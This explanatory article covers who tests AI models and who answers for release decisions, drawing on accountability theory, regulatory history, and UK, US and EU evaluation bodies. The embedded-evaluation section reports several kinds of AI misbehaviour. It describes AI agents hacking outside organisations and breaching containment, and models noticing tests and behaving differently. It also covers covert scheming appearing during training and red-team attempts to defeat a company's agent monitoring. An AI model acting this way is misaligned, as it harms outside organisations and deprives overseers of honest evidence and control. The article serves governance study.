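# Dividing authority between domain experts and accountable overseers in AI evaluation

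## Who does the work in an AI evaluation and who answers for it

An AI evaluation is a structured test or review of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer manages its risks. Companies, governments and outside research groups run evaluations before and after a new model comes out, and the results inform decisions about whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards. Specialists do the testing, including machine-learning researchers, virologists, security engineers and people who know the developer's own systems. The overseer is the person or body that decides what to do about the findings and must answer for that decision. This is usually someone other than the specialists, such as a company executive, a board, a regulator or a minister, and few of them could have run the test themselves.

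### One evaluation in six steps

A hypothetical company has trained a new model, and before release its managers want to know whether the model would help people make biological weapons.

A biosecurity adviser on the company's staff chooses the question. "Biological weapons" is too broad to test, so she narrows it to whether someone with no laboratory training could use the model's help to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. This leaves out trained biologists and every other stage of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this work risk modelling. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, nobody can turn test results into a risk assessment without working out how a capability could lead to harm.

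A virologist at an outside laboratory designs the test. She cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so she picks a harmless virus that takes similar skills to produce, and she writes down what will count as success. The laboratory's manager then runs the test. He recruits volunteers and gives half of them the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. An engineer from the company switches off the filters that would normally block dangerous answers, so that the volunteers get as much help as the model can give. A statistician interprets the result by comparing the two groups, and reports that the model made no significant difference.

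The company's head of model releases reads a summary of her report and decides to release the model with some extra monitoring. He answers for the decision to the board of directors, which can question or dismiss him. Four specialists handle the first four steps, and one overseer, who has never worked in a laboratory, handles the last two.

The steps are less separate than this makes them look. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting a result accurately can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. A statistician who never spoke to the virologist might not know how closely the harmless virus resembles a dangerous one. The early steps also aren't purely technical. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that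 the companies building the most capable models now largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it.

Two studies from February 2026 show how much the builder of a test decides in advance. Both tested whether AI models help novices with biology relevant to weapons, and they gave volunteers several of the same models, all from 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a working laboratory for eight weeks and set them tasks that together model the making of a virus. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer questions and solve design problems entirely on a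 computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores for comparison. An executive who had read only one of the studies would have a fair case for release if it was the first, or for delay if it was the second.

Interpreting the results matters just as much. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Volunteers with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. "No significant difference" correctly described the main result, but a busy overseer could easily take it to mean that AI didn't help.

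### What it means to answer for a decision

The first five steps are things a person does, while answering for the decision is a relationship between people. The standard account of this relationship comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the example, the head of releases is the actor and the board is the forum.

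Bovens holds that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, even if no one imposes them. They can be formal, like a fine or a dismissal, or informal, like a ruined reputation. Without that possibility, the actor is merely supplying information. For the same reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. If the company put the statistician's report on its website, outsiders would learn something, but no particular body would have the job of questioning the executive about it. Accountability also differs from control. If the board had ordered a second test before release, it would have been directing the executive's conduct, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense means examining conduct afterward.

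On this definition, one person can do the work and another can answer for the decision without anything having gone wrong. The virologist does not answer for the release, but she does answer for the quality of her test, and the forum for that is likely to be her own profession.

Causing a result is also different from having to answer for it. Suppose the model later helps someone produce a dangerous virus, and the engineer had left one of the filters on during the test. The engineer's slip explains much of the error, yet he may never appear before any forum. The executive acted sensibly on the report he had, but he must still explain himself to the board. Working out who caused what is part of the forum's job, so the duty to answer exists before anyone has established the cause. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists "establishing facts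 and assigning causality and responsibility" among the things accountability involves.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to halt it, and argue that no structure now connects the three. In their account, independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They want a named person on every consequential decision and a record of who challenged it beforehand. They add that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing, which is also Bovens's point about consequences.

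### Why the overseer cannot simply check

Economists describe the executive's position as a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and may want something different. The executive cannot judge how good the virologist's test is, because that would take a virologist. He also cannot fully see what she stands to gain from one answer or another.

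Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of what follows. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. Call the chance that the principal succeeds *p* and the chance that the agent succeeds *s*. If the principal knows the answer, she picks her favourite project and gains *B*. If she does not know and the agent does, her best move is to approve whatever the agent proposes, which gives her only a fraction *a* of *B*, because the agent's favourite may not be hers. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

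*pB* + (1 − *p*)*saB*.

The second term represents rubber-stamping, which is rational because an executive who overruled experts at random would do worse. To use invented numbers, if the executive can fully understand one report in ten and the specialists can fully understand eight in ten, then the specialists in effect make about seven decisions in ten (0.9 × 0.8), although the executive signs every one.

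Closer checking by the principal also gives the agent less reason to investigate. His effort makes a difference only when she has not worked out the answer herself, so its value to him is proportional to 1 − *p*. This fits AI evaluation only loosely, since a virologist reports findings rather than proposing projects, and professional pride may keep her working hard whatever the executive does. But overload and urgency, two of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole say shift real authority downwards, are familiar in AI testing. AISI names rigorous testing on tight timelines, especially before release, as a key challenge. Its light automated checks take one to two weeks from start to finish, while its deepest expert testing can take several weeks.

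The knowledge gap is wider between a client and a hired professional than between, say, a company's owners and its managers. Sharma (1997), in *Professional as agent*, names four things that might keep an expert from exploiting it: the expert's own self-control, control by the professional community, bureaucratic control, and control by the client. The head of releases can directly exercise only client control, which depends on knowledge he lacks. Independent supervisors do not eliminate the problem either. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a supervisor may depend on the company for information, access and expertise, and that outsiders may then struggle to judge the supervisor.

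### Capture, lost know-how and blurred responsibility

Capture occurs when money, careers, access or shared outlook bend an evaluator's or regulator's judgement toward the interests of those it checks. In the example, the virologist's laboratory hopes for a contract to test the next model, and the statistician has friends at the company and might like to work there. Either could favour the company without lying. The virologist, for instance, could settle on a slightly harder virus, so that fewer volunteers succeed. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on work by Bogen and others, worry that evaluators and company staff share social networks and similar ideas about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a cruder test, asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. Even in careful work, funders can hold some influence. Two funders of the trial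 by Hong and colleagues, one of them the industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board that authorised publication, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. The virologist can tell by looking that a dish of cells is unhealthy, and the engineer has a feel for which prompts get the best results from the model. When they leave, the written protocol remains but this knowledge is lost. Dawson, Watson and Boudreau (2010) argue in *Information Asymmetry in Information Systems Consulting* that when consultants use tacit knowledge, the client is left with an information gap that formal contracts cannot readily close. It is also hard to predict where tacit knowledge matters. Hong and colleagues expected novices to fail at growing cells, because people traditionally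 learn it from a mentor, but 55.3% of the volunteers who had only the internet succeeded.

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense of duty, or of anyone's liability, when many people share a task. Suppose the invented release ends badly. The adviser can truthfully say that she only framed the question, the virologist that she built the test she was asked for, the statistician that her calculations were right, and the executive that he followed the experts. Thompson (1980) described the underlying difficulty in government, where many officials contribute to a decision in many ways and it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. This is now known as the problem of many hands. An overseer may even benefit from unclear responsibility. In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan model politicians who can hand decisions to an expert bureaucrat,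 and identify conditions under which doing so gives the politician plausible deniability.

Remedies for one of these problems tend to worsen another. Rotation is the usual guard against capture. Kalkar and colleagues would rotate assignments among qualified evaluators, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. If the company in the example had to change laboratories for every model, the virologist's hopes of another contract would matter less. But each new laboratory would have to relearn what the previous one had learned. Hong and colleagues, for example, had to add an easier pass mark for using a pipette on the second day of their trial because so few volunteers had met the original one. Rotation also makes it less clear who is responsible. Bovens uses the term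 "orphaned decisions" for what remains when committee members introduce a rule and leave before anyone finds out that it works badly.

Adding reviewers brings in knowledge that the executive lacks, and a second virologist might catch the first one's mistake. It also spreads responsibility for objecting across more people. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard models several legislators watching one agency, where checking takes effort and whatever one legislator finds out becomes known to the rest. At some levels of effort, each leaves the checking to the others, and they check less in total than would be best for them as a group. Reviewers of an AI test can reason in the same way. Making one executive answer for everything would make responsibility clearer again, but it could overload the executive and lead to rubber-stamping.

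### Four arrangements

There are four competing ways to divide the roles, and each accepts some of these drawbacks to avoid others. Their supporters disagree on whether specialists can stay independent of the companies they assess, whether overseers can judge work they could not do themselves, who is accountable when many people contributed, and whether decision-makers act on what the experts find. The table outlines each arrangement. The entry for specialists inside the company follows *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The entry for licensed auditors combines the view of Kalkar and colleagues that findings should be "evidence, not verdicts" with the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose.

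| Arrangement | Who tests | Who decides | Who answers, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts advise and public officials decide | A public institute or an advisory panel | A minister or regulator | The minister or regulator, to parliament or the courts |
| Outside specialists work inside the AI company | Independent evaluators with access close to an employee's | A named senior employee oversees the company's response | That employee, with serious concerns going to the board or another oversight body |
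| Licensed auditors check the company's claims | A private independent verification organisation (IVO) | Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, each for their own purposes | The company, to a regulator or court; the auditor, for the quality of its work, to the body that oversees auditors |
| Company safety staff advise a named executive | The company's own specialists | The executive | The executive, to the chief executive or the board |

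## Experts advise and public officials decide

In a hypothetical case, a new model would raise the yearly chance of a laboratory-made epidemic from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but would also bring several vaccines to patients years early. Virologists can check both predictions, but their training does not equip them to judge whether the vaccines are worth the risk, or whether people who will never use the model should have to bear that risk. Supporters of this arrangement conclude that specialists should establish the facts and a public official should make the choice.

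The argument is that factual findings and choices about acceptable risk gain legitimacy in different ways. People have reason to trust a factual finding when competent people reached it by a sound method and others could check it. A majority vote would not make it truer. A choice about acceptable risk cannot be tested this way, but people who disagree with it can still accept it if the person who made it has to answer to them and can lose office over it. Voters can remove a government but not a virologist or the head of an AI company, so the argument counts as much against leaving the choice to developers as against leaving it to scientists.

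Supporters also expect the division to improve behaviour on both sides. A minister who has to give her own reasons for a decision gains less from pressing the experts to alter their findings, and she cannot claim that the science left her no choice. The experts have less opportunity to present a policy preference as a scientific estimate. In Bovens's terms, the minister is the actor and parliament is the forum, which can question her properly only if it knows which part of the decision was hers.

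### The Red Book

The modern version of this argument comes from chemical regulation. Around 1980, American companies complained that federal agencies bent the science of cancer risk to fit rules they already wanted, and Congress asked for a study. The result was *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book for its cover, by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee distinguished risk assessment (estimating how likely a hazard is to harm people and how badly) from risk management (deciding what to do about it given costs, law and politics). It divided assessment into four steps: establish whether a substance causes harm, estimate how the harm rises with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people encounter, and combine these into a statement of the risk and its uncertainties. It wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before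 deciding whether to regulate.

The committee asked each agency to keep assessment and regulatory decisions distinct internally, which is less separation than people often credit it with recommending. It rejected a proposal from industry representatives for a central scientific body, apart from the regulators, to do the assessing, partly because assessors cut off from regulators might answer questions that nobody needed answered. The committee also thought that assessment involved policy. It listed dozens of points at which the science is inconclusive and the assessor has to choose, such as whether benign tumours in rats count as evidence of cancer, and it wanted agencies to settle those choices in advance through guidelines.

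### Who draws the line

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, examined the scientific committees that advise the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. She argued that advisers and officials negotiate the line between science and policy case by case, and that whoever gets a question classed as scientific gains the power to settle it.

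One of her cases concerns Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the EPA proposed to ban it because animal studies linked it to cancer. The agency's panel of outside scientists judged the studies too weak to support an estimate of the risk, and the EPA dropped the ban and asked for new tests. In 1989, after early results from those tests and a public outcry, the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food in the US. The panel's criticism of the studies was scientific, but the panel had in effect also decided how strong the evidence must be before a government acts. That decision depends on whether one would rather ban a useful chemical by mistake or leave children eating a harmful one.

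Jasanoff did not want to abolish advisory committees. She found that they worked best when they had some freedom to work out with the agency who would handle what. She thought they should aim for knowledge that scientists can respect and officials can act on, without waiting for certainty.

Her objection applies easily to AI testing. When the virologist in the hypothetical evaluation chose what would count as success, she also helped decide how dangerous the model would look.

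Defenders of the separation reply that specialists can hand such choices back. Richard Rudner had claimed that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether that is probable enough. On this view, the EPA's panel could have said what the flawed studies suggested and how unsure it was, and AI testers can give an overseer the success rates and the margin of error instead of reporting "no significant difference". Gregor Betz argued in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that where the probabilities themselves are doubtful, scientists can still hedge their findings until nobody could reasonably dispute them.

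*Science and Decisions* (National Research Council, 2009) kept scientific assessment separate from policy decisions so that officials could not steer an assessment toward a choice they had already made. But it called for officials, scientists and affected people to agree at the start on what the assessment was for.

With these replies, much of the original argument holds. They work well at the end of an evaluation, when specialists have results and uncertainties to report, but less well at the start, when somebody has to decide which dangers to test for and there are no probabilities to report yet. If officials help make that decision, as the 2009 committee wanted, they can also choose which dangers go untested.

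### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government separated testing AI systems from deciding whether to release them. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers promised that the institute would not regulate, declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. The institute is part of that department. No Act of Parliament created it, and it cannot order a company to hand over a model. Developers give it access before release voluntarily.

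The department appoints AISI's leaders and employs its staff, who choose the tests within a mission that ministers set. AISI shares the results with developers and with officials in Britain and allied governments, and publishes what it thinks is safe to release. The technology secretary answers to Parliament for all of this.

However, the British arrangement departs from the theory because the developer decides whether to release a model. Voters can remove the technology secretary, but the general power to block a release belongs to a company executive whom they cannot remove. Ministers decide on policy, and in their founding paper they expressed only the hope that testing would allow "better informed decision-making by governments and companies".

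The experts are also closer to politics than the theory suggests. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, as its chief technology officer. This gives the institute a direct way to get its findings to the prime minister, but it also means the same person helps produce the evidence and advises on what to do about it.

### The US centre inside a standards agency

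The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. Like AISI, it tests models by agreement and cannot stop a release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release. CAISI had to renegotiate earlier partnerships to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary. The department therefore shapes the terms on which the centre's specialists work, as well as picking its leaders. The secretary answers to Congress, which controls the budget.

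Members of Congress have had trouble finding out what the specialists learn. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. NIST has since invited comments, until 22 February 2027, on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, but guidance on testing does not show Congress how any particular model performed. NIST has also posted material about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August.

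CAISI began without a statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year, twice the most that Congress had allowed it for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient. He proposed raising the amount to $100 million and removing the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. In November, according to ABC News, the centre was still receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

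### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union comes closest to the arrangement the theory describes, because the officials who receive the advice can act on it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and AI agents. The Act provides for the office's scientific panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the details.

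The Commission appoints the panel's members, for renewable terms of two years, after an open call for applications. The regulation allows up to 60 members, and the Commission filled every place when it announced the first members on 1 June 2026. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of associated countries such as Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The members recommend a chair, whom the Commission then appoints. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher.

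Members serve in a personal capacity. During their term they may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of interests that covers close family, and the AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks these rules. For other conflicts of interest, the rules rely mostly on disclosure. They don't prevent members from advising several governments. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is on the European Commission's list of members and also sits on AISI's advisory board.

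The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that the AI Office has to consider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out the grounds for one, and the regulation supplies most of the procedure:

1. Members start preparing an alert, which they can do at any time without a request from the Commission. They need reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.
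2. The panel votes. At least a simple majority of its members must agree, which means 31 of the present 60.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel, with the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and its reasons.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. It may ask for more information, and the two weeks then run only from the day it has everything.
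5. The AI Office either closes the alert or takes action, by demanding documents, evaluating the model or asking the provider for changes. Before acting it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

The panel can therefore make the AI Office look at a model but cannot make it act. Some of the smaller rules also favour the officials. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a company, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The Office jointly runs the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for that work.

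Evidence may be harder to get than votes. If members suspect that a company is withholding information, the member leading the task needs the support of a third of the panel to request it. The AI Office must then agree that the request is necessary and proportionate before the Commission can send it to the company. Any documents the company provides go to the lead member and two colleagues, so most of those voting on an alert might not have seen them.

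The panel has had little time to build a record. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission was planning to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor general-purpose models for a year, because its own full investigative powers would not begin until August 2026. The Commission then took ten months of that year to appoint the panel's members.

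The first real demand on the panel came in the autumn, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. Members held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they then contributed to the AI Office's list of questions for the two companies. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission's account, which runs to 25 November 2026, mentions no qualified alert. One could exist without the public knowing, since the Commission may withhold confidential business information.

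The panel gained some influence by helping to write those questions, but the inquiry belonged to the officials. It is unclear how far the officials can take it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about themselves, which the panel's present powers hardly provide.

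The public has less control over the officials who decide here than in Britain. Voters do not elect the commissioners. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss all the commissioners together by a two-thirds vote but cannot dismiss one individually. Of the three systems, this one gives officials the clearest power to act on expert advice, but it is also the one where the public would find it hardest to remove them.

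### Who should build the tests

All three bodies depend on tests, and whoever designs the tests makes many of the choices that worried Jasanoff. In a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways of assigning that work.

| Who develops the evaluation | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A public institute alone | Independence from companies; secure handling of secrets; access to classified information | High cost; little help to outside groups that might develop tests |
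| A public institute with contracted experts | Specialised knowledge; easier oversight; access to classified information | High cost; effort spent on coordination |
| Outside groups with grants from an institute or AI companies | Freedom to experiment; chances to replicate results; a larger pool of test developers | Weaker quality control; less public accountability |
| AI companies | Deep expertise; lower cost | Conflict of interest; weaker quality control and oversight |

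The memo recommends deciding case by case who should build each evaluation. The first step is to identify who could build it, considering skills, security clearances, money and access to the model. The next is to compare those candidates on speed and on whether they are independent enough for the danger in question. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the choice depends on whether a public body would notice if the test did not work.

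Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues would keep that work inside government. To test whether a model makes unclassified knowledge easier to use, they would pay several outside groups to develop tests and perhaps require companies to develop some too, provided that others can verify them. They recommend the same mix for tests of cyber misuse that need no inside access.

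This is sensible, though it demands a lot of the public body. To verify a company's test, an institute needs people who could nearly have built it, and it cannot hire them on a small budget. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that an institute could become a single point of failure if its funding fell. The same could happen if a government kept paying the specialists but assigned them to other work.

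### When officials change the assignment

Britain and the US both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025 and changed the institutes' work. In February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The previous government's founding paper had made "societal impacts" one of four priorities for testing, including biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. By June 2026 the institute's examples of its research areas did not include bias, but they still included studies of how AI might manipulate people. The government had therefore narrowed the institute's work on social effects without ending it.

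The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI. SSTI, a group that follows technology policy, reported that the department had made CAISI industry's main government contact for testing. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including spreading AI through the US economy, getting American AI adopted abroad and tracking competition with China. Two of the five concerned security, and none used the word "safety". Later in 2026 the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

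Its leadership has been just as unsettled. ABC News reported that a director appointed in April 2026 left within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has been filling in since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, added that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Some legislators already treat the White House as the decision-maker. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes how two senators from opposite parties asked the chair of the president's AI task force and the director of the White House science office for a comprehensive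 approach to AI safety.

Someone who favours separating expertise from decision can accept much of this. Which dangers deserve attention is partly a question of values, and Britain, like the US, had changed its government between the founding of its institute and the renaming. On this view, the real failure would be an institute that kept its old priorities whatever the voters decided. That defence applies to a change of questions announced in public, but not to a halt in publication, which leaves voters less able to judge the officials who were given the decisions because voters can remove them. Yet changing the questions can have a similar effect to halting publication, because a minister who dislikes what testers might find about bias doesn't have to overrule them if they have stopped testing for it.

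Lawmakers can make redirection harder. The AI Act sets the grounds for a qualified alert, so the Commission cannot change them by renaming the panel, and members can raise an alert on a subject the AI Office would rather avoid. But their protection has a time limit, because all 60 terms end in mid-2028 and the Commission will decide which members to reappoint.

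## Outside specialists work inside the AI company

Officials who rely on outside testers can learn only about what those testers can access, which so far has mostly been the model itself. In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that third-party evaluators typically work through an API, which lets them send requests to a model over the internet and read its responses. They cannot see how the company trains the model, which jobs its staff give it, or whether anyone checks what it does. In an embedded assessment, outside specialists work in the company's offices with access close to an employee's. The company still makes every decision, but the specialists can see what it is deciding about.

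### What tests of a finished model miss

AI companies use their most capable models internally, often long before the public can. The models work as agents on tasks such as writing code, running experiments and helping to train their successors, and they may have fewer restrictions than the versions on sale. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why outside evaluators need to work inside these companies. First, some of the worst dangers may arise during internal use, for example if a model with unintended goals tampered with the training of the next one. Second, the danger also depends on the company's habits, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo credits these two points partly to METR, a research group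 that measures what AI agents can do. Third, models can notice when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently.

A late test can miss changes that happen during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be in a test in 2% of cases at the start of one phase of training and in over 20% by the end. They also warn that signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing something else, can show up midway through training and later disappear from view. An evaluator would need saved copies from during training to see such signs, because the final version would no longer show them.

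The argument is weaker for other kinds of test. The hypothetical virologist needs volunteers, a laboratory and a model with its filters off. Working at the company would add little except better security for the model. Charnock and colleagues also accept that evaluators could in theory work remotely, with the same access as a remote employee. They prefer on-site work because evaluators can question staff as problems come up and the company can keep its secrets on its own machines.

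### Two visits and two pledges

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic, trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses, and that Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for working inside the company, since a remote tester would probably have missed that flaw.

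The second visit showed how much evidence can remain unavailable to evaluators even when they work on site. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, went to OpenAI to study how its agents had behaved when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators were due to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI let them return to fix shortcomings in their early drafts. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. An estimated tenth of the OpenAI agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The evaluators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and OpenAI could redact almost anything that was not already public.

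In September the heads of the two companies promised more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He offered an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September by pledging "employee-like access", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

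The promises were part of a wider call by AI company leaders to slow the development of the most capable models. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), embedded evaluators were to be the first step. Someone must be able to inspect a company's training runs to check its claim that it has limited them.

### GovAI's seven questions

"Employee-like access" could mean a senior safety researcher's access or a new marketing recruit's. It also leaves open how long the visitors may stay and what they may publish. On 21 September, nine days after Altman's pledge, Charnock and colleagues published their paper, which divides the arrangement into seven questions for a company and its evaluators to settle in advance.

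| Question | Options | What GovAI's researchers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security limits on those agents; whether models behave as their developers intend (alignment) | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they get information? | From the company's systems, its staff or its documents | All three, with the access of the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
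| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they meet agreed criteria; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | When the company chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms protect each side? | Access rights; security rules; evaluators' independence; legal protection | All four, settled before work begins |
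| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where do serious concerns go? | No set route; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, with a government route to follow |

The recommended scope is much broader than anything tried so far. When they wrote, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested the security limits on agents. Monitoring can fail because it does not cover an agent, misses the agent's harmful act, or raises a warning that nobody reads in time. METR's visit to Anthropic dealt with the first two failures. The third may need the most attention, since Anthropic acknowledges it has not extensively evaluated the stages at which summaries of suspicious activity reach human reviewers.

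The alignment work would be harder still. The evaluators would judge whether a company's current methods will still work on its models in three, six and twelve months, partly by interviewing the researchers who use those methods. This takes about as much expertise as a senior alignment researcher has, and few people outside the companies have it.

Evaluators who draw on systems, staff and documents can check each against the others. For instance, a written policy might require a human to approve any new permission for an agent, while an engineer explains that approvals have become automatic. A test of the live system could then show whether the engineer is right. Charnock and colleagues want companies to grant requests for further relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason.

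Charnock and colleagues favour keeping evaluators at the company continuously because companies keep changing their models, tools and monitoring, so a finding from March may be out of date by June. Regulators station resident inspectors at American nuclear plants for similar reasons. Evaluators who stay can also check whether a repair worked. But people who share an office for a year may become reluctant to criticise one another, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the findings. Where there are too few evaluators for a continuous presence, they would accept regular visits, with extra ones after incidents. They are wary of letting the company choose the timing, because it might invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. Surprise visits avoid that problem, but the company may need notice to vet the visitors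 and arrange secure access.

Companies have reason to hesitate, since visiting evaluators might overhear trade secrets or find something that embarrasses the company in court. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that admits evaluators takes on risks that a more secretive rival avoids. The paper's proposed safeguards include company-owned laptops, supervised workspaces, waiting periods before an evaluator may join a competitor, and a narrow right to redact sensitive details. In return, the company would promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

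Some companies might also want an exit clause that lets them block publication of the findings. Charnock and colleagues concede that this could persuade more companies to take part, but the public would learn only that an assessment had taken place, even if its findings were damning. Their final recommendation is that evaluators keep editorial control over the report's conclusions and say whether any redaction affects them. The company would then publish a response listing the recommendations it accepts and explaining why it rejects the others.

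### Where a serious concern goes

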